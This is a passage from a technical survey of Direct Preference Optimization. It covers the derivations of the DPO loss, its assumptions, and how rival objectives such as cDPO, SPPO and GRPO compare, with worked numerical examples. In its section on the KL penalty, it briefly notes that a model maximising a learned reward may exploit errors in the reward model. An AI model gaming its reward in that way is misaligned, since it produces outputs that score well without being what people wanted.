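# What rival theoretical derivations of the same alignment objective are worth as evidence

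## Preference training and the first derivation of DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Training minimizes a single loss, also called an objective, which is a function of the model and the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and derived this loss from an argument about reward and human choice. Others have since derived the same loss from different starting points, and many have changed parts of it to make variants.

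### Preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y|x)$. This distribution over responses is called a policy in reinforcement learning. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers. Examples alone provide little information about which of two fluent answers people would prefer.

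A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four continuations of a text and had them pick the best. They had tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful. The labels were still noisy. On four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of sentiment questions and 46% of questions about summaries. Any model of such choices therefore has to allow for labellers picking the worse response fairly often.

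Before DPO, the standard way to use these data was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses so that preferred ones tend to score higher. They then let the language model generate responses and adjust it towards those with high scores. The second stage takes a lot of computation, because the model must keep generating new responses, and it is sensitive to the choice of settings. DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor the sampling.

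### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, both methods need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The DPO derivation depends on the fact that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities.

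Ernst Zermelo used the formula for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen motivations for it, from axioms about choice to the rules of pub pool. They also note that its main rival, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, usually gives very similar results when fitted, even though it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. A good fit to data is therefore a weak reason to prefer one curve over the other.

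The model requires odds to multiply along a chain, so if A beats B two times to one and B beats C three times to one, A must beat C six times to one. People break this rule in two ways that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Their preferences can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A because a different quality decides each comparison, and different annotators can want different things. The model also does not allow anyone to decline to choose, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *DPO Unchained*, since the two probabilities for a pair must add up to one even when a person finds the answers incomparable.

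### The KL penalty

A learned reward is only an estimate. If developers maximise it without restraint, the model may find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives for adding a penalty. The penalty compares the model in training with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

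$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over responses sampled from $\pi$, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ determines how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

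Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model's output varied and to keep the model within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### From reward to loss

Fix a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$. The developer wants the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty:

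$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The solution has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each response starts from its reference probability and gains or loses according to the exponential of its reward. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

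$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

To see that $\pi^*$ really is the best policy, put this expression for $r$ into $J$. The reference terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

an identity that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses for the same proof. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

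None of that was new in 2023. Ziegler and colleagues had written down the optimal policy in 2019 and, on a task with a known reward, estimated its score. Their trained models scored well below that estimate after two million sampled continuations, but more training closed most of the gap.

DPO's inventors took the equation for the reward and used it in the other direction. On its own it is useless for computation, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler's continuations were only 24 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 50,257, and that already allows more than $10^{112}$ of them. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ therefore appears twice with opposite signs and drops out:

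$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)]\big), \qquad h^*(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

One step remains. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes its place, and training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. That is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of their probability over the dataset $D$:

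$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The quantity $h_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$. The margin is the quantity inside $\sigma$, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios.

### One pair, worked through

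This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Before training, the model and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, the modelled chance of the recorded choice is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

Suppose that after some training the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3. The preferred response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The modelled preference probability is $\sigma(0.5)$ = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47.

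The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 therefore give the same loss as any other pair in which the preferred response's log-ratio is 5 higher, even though the preferred response is now less probable than it was at the start of training.

The example also shows how strongly a small $\beta$ magnifies preferences. If people choose one response over another 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry difference in reward is log 4, about 1.39. To match it at $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios must differ by 13.9, which multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by $4^{10}$, or roughly a million. At the optimum, the model therefore almost never gives the less popular response, unless the reference model strongly favoured it.

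### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is short and correct. The conclusion, that minimising this loss yields the policy RLHF was after, needs all of the following.

1. Every response to a prompt has one true reward, common to all annotators, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. The training pairs are a sample of such choices, large and varied enough to fix the differences in reward between responses.
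3. The developer's goal is expected reward minus $\beta$ times this particular divergence. A different measure of distance would in general lead to a different optimum and a different loss.
4. $\beta$ is greater than zero.
5. The reference model gives every response a probability above zero, and $Z(x)$ is finite. Where the reference probability is zero the implied reward is undefined, and Raheja and Pochhi add that it is poorly calibrated where that probability is merely small.
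6. The reward belongs to the complete response, which counts as a single action.
7. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt.
8. The model is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$.
9. Training actually reaches the minimum of the loss.

Some of these premises are easy to grant, because the developer picks $\beta$ and the way people collect the data guarantees a common prompt. The premise about flexibility is harder to grant. *Direct Preference Optimization* states it explicitly, deriving the optimum for a "general non-parametric policy class", that is, a model free to set the probability of each response separately. Real models have far fewer parameters than possible responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

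Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a small example in which this makes the model worse. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and the three probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$, which necessarily lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. If the data contain only these comparisons and $\beta = 1$, $\theta$ settles at 1. The probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. The failure persists even with unlimited data from a perfect Bradley–Terry chooser, so noise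 is not the cause.

RLHF would at least not have lowered the average reward here, because it optimises average reward minus the penalty, within the limits of the model. Those limits still affect RLHF. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a model family does not contain the ideal policy, the best policy in the family may be very different from it.

The loss is still meaningful when the flexibility premise fails, because any policy that training produces is exactly optimal for some reward, namely $\beta$ times its own log-ratio. But that reward is no longer guaranteed to be the one behind people's choices. There is a similar gap with the KL penalty, which has no term of its own in the loss and enters only through the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the constraint therefore holds at the optimal solution but not during training.

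### Derivations, readings and ablations

The argument from reward to loss is a derivation, meaning that it starts from stated premises, arrives at a loss and shows that minimising the loss achieves some goal. It comes with a reading, which is an interpretation of what the parts of the loss stand for. In this first reading, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is a reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss by treating each token as a separate action, but they read the model's outputs as estimates of future reward.

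An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed, is a different kind of evidence. Each DPO training step pushes the parameters towards a higher log-probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. These two pushes can interfere with each other, and Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single step can make the preferred response less probable. Both pushes are weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.38 in the worked example, so pairs the model still ranks wrongly count for more. When DPO's inventors removed this weight, the model's text degenerated. That result is about the loss itself and would hold even if every premise about human choice were false.

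Three questions follow. What do we learn from another derivation of the DPO loss when we already have one? Do derivations, or the interpretations attached to them, predict how trained models behave? And how much should an argument of this kind count when a controlled experiment provides evidence on the same point?

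## When two objectives count as the same

Another derivation strengthens the case for DPO only if it arrives at the DPO loss. Researchers use different tests to decide whether two methods share an objective. Some compare formulas, some compare the optimal policies, and some check only that the two losses push a model in broadly the same direction.

### Five senses of sameness

Two losses have the same formula if algebra turns one into the other. They then give the same number for every model and dataset, so apart from rounding errors, training does not depend on which version a developer uses.

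Two losses have the same gradients if they push the parameters in the same direction, and equally hard, at every point. Many papers relax this test by allowing each pair its own positive weight. For one preference pair, the gradient of any loss that depends only on the margin $m$, and falls as $m$ rises, has the form

$$-w\,\nabla_\theta\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big],\qquad w>0.$$

If $w$ can be any positive number, every such loss passes.

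The weights matter once labels conflict. When people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, about 1.39. If an exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, replaces the logistic one, the minimum is at log 2, about 0.69. Both losses still move the margin in the same direction for each labeled pair. But at a margin of 1, minimizing the average logistic loss widens the gap between the scores of A and B, while minimizing the average exponential loss narrows it.

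Losses with quite different formulas can have the same minimiser, and therefore the same best policy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, compare losses by this minimiser, which they call the target distribution. One of their losses is the KL divergence between the policy and a target whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of reward. Another is the squared error between the true difference in reward and the difference implied by the policy's probabilities. Both are lowest at the same policy. A model that cannot represent that policy may learn different policies under the two losses, because they penalise errors differently.

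Requiring only the same ranking is a looser test. The logistic and exponential losses both rank A above B, but by very different amounts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the logistic loss raises the odds of A over B about a million-fold, as in the earlier example, and the exponential loss only about a thousand-fold.

Using the same training procedure is a separate requirement from having the same formula, because the formula does not specify where the responses come from, who labels them or whether the reference model stays fixed. Two developers can minimise the same loss and get different models if one trains on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs and the other on pairs the model has just generated.

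Sharing a template is weaker than any of these. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) starts from a general loss with a free function and recovers published DPO variants by choosing that function. Fitting the same template doesn't make those variants the same objective, just as two different lines can both fit $y = ax + b$.

### The Opal algorithm

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes an algorithm, Opal, to answer the question in its title. Given a loss, Opal outputs either a canonical form (a standard way of writing the loss) or a witness (a concrete example proving that the loss has no such form).

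Opal starts from a score $f(x,y)$ for each response and takes the difference between two scores as the margin. It then describes every loss as a sequence of three operations on that margin:

- Add puts in an extra term, $\phi(y) - \phi(z)$ for responses $y$ and $z$. The reference model enters DPO this way, with $\phi = -\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
- Reweight multiplies the margin by a weight.
- Link applies a function to the margin. In DPO this is the logistic loss.

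A loss is reducible if it meets three conditions. Every added term must be a difference between scores of single responses. Every weight must depend only on the prompt, so all pairs for one prompt count equally. Every link must be strictly monotone, meaning it always rises or always falls.

The condition on added terms is simple to check. If the margin of $a$ over $b$ is 2 and that of $b$ over $c$ is 3, then the margin of $a$ over $c$ must be 5. Equivalently, the margins around any cycle of three responses must add up to zero.

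For a reducible loss, Opal merges all the additions into one score $\Phi$, all the weights into one weight $s(x)$ and all the links into one function $g$. Adding a constant to every score does not change any margin, so Opal shifts $\Phi$ until the scores sum to zero over the possible responses. It then converts the result into a short code called a hash, and methods with the same hash count as equivalent. A witness that a loss is not reducible can be a cycle that does not sum to zero, two pairs with unequal weights at the same prompt, or one pair whose weight changes with the other responses in its group.

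Gaikwad applied this to 33 methods. Twenty-five were reducible and fell into 14 canonical forms. The largest class has ten members: DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO and rDPO. SimPO and ORPO together form another class. Of the eight methods that Opal labels irreducible, five break the condition on weights. The other three optimise single tokens or whole trajectories without comparing pairs, and Gaikwad says they fall outside the framework.

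Gaikwad defines equivalence as identical preference orderings and identical optimal decisions, which is the ranking test, but draws the stronger conclusion that equivalent objectives share a global optimum. In an appendix proposition, Gaikwad allows two objectives to have different links and still concludes that their gradients always have the same sign and vanish at the same points. The logistic and exponential losses are a counterexample. They use the same scores and strictly monotone links, but when 80% of labellers agree, their gradients vanish at different margins.

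It is also unclear whether objectives with different links can count as the same. Opal's table puts IPO, which uses DPO's score with a squared loss, in a different class from DPO. But it puts cDPO, which also changes only the loss function, in DPO's class. The paper gives two criteria, and neither produces the ten methods in the table. If the whole canonical form has to match, cDPO should not be in DPO's class, and if only $\Phi$ has to match, IPO should be in it too.

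### Smoothed labels

The "c" in cDPO stands for conservative. The method assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong and mixes in the loss for the reversed pair:

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The slope of the cDPO loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, while the slope of the DPO loss is $\sigma(m) - 1$. For a pair that always has the same label, DPO's slope is negative at every margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and there is no best value. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, cDPO's slope reaches zero at $\sigma(m) = 0.9$, a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. Beyond that point, the cDPO loss rises with the margin while the DPO loss keeps falling. At a margin of 3, the slope is −0.05 for DPO and +0.05 for cDPO.

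DPO and cDPO have different formulas, gradients and minimisers, but they agree on the ranking of any single pair. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer the first response, DPO's loss is minimised at $\sigma(m) = p$ and cDPO's at $\sigma(m) = 0.1 + 0.8p$, and each value is above one half exactly when $p$ is. But cDPO's loss falls and then rises as $m$ increases, so it breaks Opal's condition that links be monotone.

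The class also contains rDPO, which handles wrong labels in the opposite way. It subtracts a share of the reversed pair's loss and rescales the result, so it pushes the margin up harder than DPO does. A developer who replaced cDPO with rDPO because their hashes match would get a loss that keeps pushing the margin up indefinitely, where cDPO stops at 2.2.

### The self-play loss

SPPO is a harder case because its derivation has little in common with DPO's. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from a game in which two language models each produce a response, and the one whose response is preferred wins. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. The derivation does not require the Bradley–Terry model, so preferences may run in cycles.

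A standard algorithm for such games updates the current policy $\pi_t$ in rounds:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t|x)}.$$

Here $P(y\succ\pi_t|x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from the current policy, and $\eta$ determines the size of the step. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} = \eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t|x) - \log Z_t(x).$$

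At this point the DPO derivation would subtract one response's equation from the other's, which removes $Z_t$. SPPO keeps the equations separate, replaces $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$, and fits each log-ratio to its target by least squares. *S-SPPO* (2026), a paper on a later variant, likewise describes SPPO as regressing log-ratios towards preference probabilities and DPO as maximising the likelihood of choices under Bradley–Terry.

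For a single pair with a certain label, let $\beta = 1/\eta$, and let $a$ and $b$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues write the loss as the expression on the left, and expanding the squares gives the one on the right:

$$\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12(a-b-1)^2 + \tfrac12(a+b)^2.$$

The DPO loss depends only on the margin $a-b$. The SPPO loss also contains $a+b$, so no function of the margin can equal it. At $\beta = 0.1$, changing the log-ratios from $a = 2$ and $b = -3$ to $a = -1$ and $b = -6$ leaves the DPO loss unchanged but raises the SPPO loss from 0.13 to 0.37. The SPPO loss thus penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability that the DPO loss does not reflect. Wu, Sun and colleagues consider this particularly important when each prompt has only one pair.

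The gradients therefore differ, even if each pair can be given its own positive weight, and so do the minimisers. Suppose the current model gives only A or B, equally often, and people prefer A 80% of the time. Against a random response from the model, A wins 65% of the time and B wins 35%, counting a response matched against itself as half a win. One exact round of the game update sets $a-b$ to 0.3, while DPO's margin on the same preferences settles at 1.39. Later rounds start from the updated model and widen the gap between A and B, since the equilibrium here is always to answer A. Both methods rank A above B. They would also agree on the ranking of any number of responses if choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because a higher reward would then mean a higher win rate.

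Gaikwad uses DPO and SPPO as the worked example of Opal. He gives an SPPO margin "after simplification", observes that it matches DPO's, and concludes that switching between the methods does not change the optimisation target. But the SPPO loss, which he never writes out, is not a function of that margin. The procedures also differ. In each round of SPPO, the model generates new responses, a small preference model estimates their win rates, and the previous round's model becomes the new reference.

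Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and RSO, which are also in the class, need the same care. According to Wu, Sun and colleagues, the practical version of DNO uses the DPO loss instead of the loss its inventors derived. Opal's classification of DNO is then correct for the code, but leaves open whether the derivation leads to that loss. RSO samples candidate responses from an estimate of the optimal policy before it trains on pairs. This is a difference in data, so it can't be found by comparing formulas.

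### The dispute over GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model generates a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and a program or reward model gives each a reward $r_i$. Each response then gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

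Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is DPO in another form. They take the case where each answer is either correct (reward 1) or incorrect (reward 0). If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each incorrect one has advantage $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The GRPO objective then becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the difference between the average term for correct answers and the average term for incorrect ones. DPO also raises one response relative to another, but it uses one response on each side of the comparison, where GRPO uses several.

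Wu, Ma and colleagues connect GRPO and DPO by defining a loss as contrastive if its gradient is a weighted push towards positive examples minus a weighted push towards negative ones, with whatever weights the particular loss requires. Both methods qualify, and the paper concludes that they "optimize the same underlying objective". The definition is very broad. It allows the weight on negative examples to be zero, so ordinary supervised training on good answers qualifies too. The analysis also leaves out GRPO's KL penalty.

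Two later papers obtain similar results. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO with binary rewards as a weighted sum over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) accurately describes its theorem as an equivalence "up to positive weighting". The theorem applies to binary rewards without clipping (a limit on the size of each update).

Gaikwad's example concerns those weights. Four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group containing only the best two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. In the full group of four, the gap between them is about 0.9. The gap also depends on the group when rewards are binary. A correct and an incorrect answer then differ in advantage by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of answers in the group that are correct. This is 2 in a group of two, 2.3 when one answer in four is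 correct and 4.1 when one in sixteen is. DPO's weight on a pair, by contrast, depends only on that pair and the model.

The two results are compatible. Wu, Ma and colleagues show that the gradients have the same general form when the weights are free, and Gaikwad shows that the weights follow different rules. Gaikwad cites their paper as support, saying it identified GRPO's normalisation as a source of distinct behaviour, though their main argument is for the opposite conclusion.

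Neither result determines whether the minimisers agree. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, also study binary rewards without a penalty. They show that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, maximises the average probability $p$ of a correct answer, while GRPO with large groups approximately maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. A flexible enough model reaches the same optimum under both objectives, with all its probability on correct answers. A limited model has to trade questions off against one another, so the choice of objective matters. The arcsine objective weights a question by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a question the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as one it gets right half the time.

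For groups of two, Davis and Recht's formula reduces to $p$ itself, so GRPO has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE. In the main experiment in *It Takes Two*, groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen on mathematics benchmarks with an eighth of the generated responses. Each batch held 512 responses in both settings, and the learning rate was eight times higher for groups of two. The result is good evidence that large groups are unnecessary, but weak evidence for an equivalence with DPO, because the experiment did not train a model with DPO and an ordinary policy-gradient account fits the result equally well.

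With the KL penalty included, the minimisers do differ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) works out the policies at which GRPO stops changing. RLHF's optimum, which DPO shares when its premises hold, multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward. GRPO's policies take a different form because its penalty behaves like the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, and because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Changing both features restores the RLHF optimum.

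Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found an accuracy gap between a GRPO variant and DPO in one comparison and says that the gap partially contradicts the equivalence. Such a gap would contradict a claim that the two are the same training procedure, but Wu, Ma and colleagues do not make that claim. They name the source of the data as a main difference, since GRPO learns from responses the model has just generated and DPO learns from a fixed dataset.

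### Which sense a claim needs

Several derivations support one DPO loss only if each ends at the same formula, the negative log of $\sigma(\text{margin})$, with the same log-ratios inside. Derivations that share only a minimiser set the same goal for training, but every step towards it may differ. By this standard, the game-theoretic argument for SPPO is not another derivation of the DPO loss.

Guarantees about the best policy carry over between losses with the same minimiser, but only if the model can represent that minimiser and training reaches it. Claims about what happens during training, such as whether preferred responses become less probable, require the same gradients and the same data; equivalence up to a positive weighting is not enough. The same ranking is enough for claims about which of two responses a trained model scores higher. To attribute a difference in results to the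 loss, an experimenter has to keep the rest of the training procedure fixed, including the source of the responses.

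## Three other routes to the DPO loss

The original derivation starts from a reward for the whole response. Three later derivations also arrive at the negative log of $\sigma(\text{margin})$. One starts from a reward for each token. Another starts from the assumption that people compare responses by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best available choice. The last treats the data as a classification problem and makes no assumption about how people choose.

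### Each token as an action

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF adjusts a model token by token, but the original DPO derivation treats a response as a single choice. To remove this mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the usual reinforcement learning model for a series of choices. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Generation starts at the prompt, $s_0$, and stops at a final state, $s_T$.

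Each token can now earn its own reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies to the sum of these rewards over a response. The developer wants the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,h_\pi(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $h_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the token's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under $\pi$ and its probability under the reference model. Token probabilities multiply, so the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. If $r(x,y)$ stands for the summed reward, this is the same objective as in the original derivation.

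Two functions describe the best policy. The value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the highest total the model can expect from that point on, after the penalty. The Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ measures the total for choosing token $a$ now and continuing optimally. Rafailov and colleagues count the reference model's log-probability as part of what a token earns, which gives

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad V^*(s_T)=0.$$

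This is a Bellman equation: it expresses the worth of an action through the worth of the state that follows. The value of a state in turn depends on the Q-function:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the largest $Q^*$ here. The formula is a smooth version of that maximum, so researchers call $Q^*$ a soft Q-function. For two tokens with $Q^*$ values of 1 and 0, the formula gives 1.31 at $\beta=1$ and barely more than 1 at $\beta=0.1$.

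The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

A language model computes token probabilities the same way, by exponentiating each token's score, called a logit, and dividing by the total. So $\beta$ times the logits can serve as a Q-function, which is why Rafailov and colleagues describe a language model as one. The probabilities determine this Q-function only up to a constant for each state, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.

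To get back to rewards, take the logarithm of the policy equation, which gives $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_t) + \beta\log\pi^*(a_t|s_t)$. Put this into the Bellman equation and solve for the reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\,h^*(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $h^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the token's log-ratio under the best policy. Now add up the rewards over the response. The value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes and only the values at the two ends remain. The last one is zero:

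$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + V^*(s_0).$$

Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices then gives the DPO loss.

Comparing this with the original equation for the reward shows that $V^*(s_0)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the two derivations cancel the same quantity. The token-level derivation builds it up step by step from the end of the response, while the original writes it as a single sum over all responses.

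### What a token's log-ratio represents

In the token-level derivation, $\beta$ times a single token's log-ratio equals $r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$. This is the token's advantage, the value of choosing that token minus the value of the state in which the model chooses it. Rafailov and colleagues call it the optimal advantage, but they also define the advantage as $Q^*-V^*$. The two agree only if $Q^*$ leaves out the reference term. Their $Q^*$ includes it, so $Q^*-V^*$ equals $\beta\log\pi^*$, which doesn't contain the reference model.

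A small example shows how advantage differs from reward. Let $\beta=1$, and let every response have two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. The reference model gives each option a probability of one half. Only the second token earns a reward: log 6 for C after A, log 2 for D after A, and 0 for either token after B. The exponentials of the total rewards are 6, 2, 1 and 1, so the best policy gives AC, AD, BC and BD probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

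Token A has a reward of 0, but the best policy chooses it 80% of the time because better continuations follow it. Its log-ratio is log(0.8/0.5), or log 1.6. After A, the policy chooses C 75% of the time, so C's log-ratio is log 1.5, although its reward is log 6. The two log-ratios add up to log 2.4. Adding the prompt's value, log 2.5, gives the total reward of log 6, since 2.4 × 2.5 = 6.

Many other token rewards lead to exactly the same policy. Suppose A earns log 4 immediately, and C and D after it earn log 1.5 and log 0.5. The totals for AC and AD are still log 6 and log 2, so people's choices between complete responses are the same, and so is every log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that if $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a response, adding $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward changes neither the optimal policy nor the preferences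 between responses to one prompt. The free constant in the logits is another form of the same freedom.

Comparisons of complete responses can't determine which tokens people found good or bad, which limits the token-level reading. Many sets of token rewards fit the comparisons equally well, and training selects one of them, the advantages.

Once the constants are fixed, though, reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of the response. Their proof relies on text never returning to an earlier state, because every token makes it longer. The proof would not work for a robot that can walk back to where it started.

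### Regret instead of reward

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) question the assumption that people compare total rewards. Suppose an agent earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and a person watches two short clips in which it doesn't get there. The agent moves towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split, although most people would prefer the first.

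Earlier work by Bradley Knox and colleagues had proposed that people judge regret, $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$. This is the advantage with its sign reversed. Hejna and colleagues keep the logistic formula but use advantages in place of rewards:

$$p(\tau_w\succ\tau_l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_w}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau_l}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Here $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ are the preferred and rejected sequences of actions. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later steps count for less.

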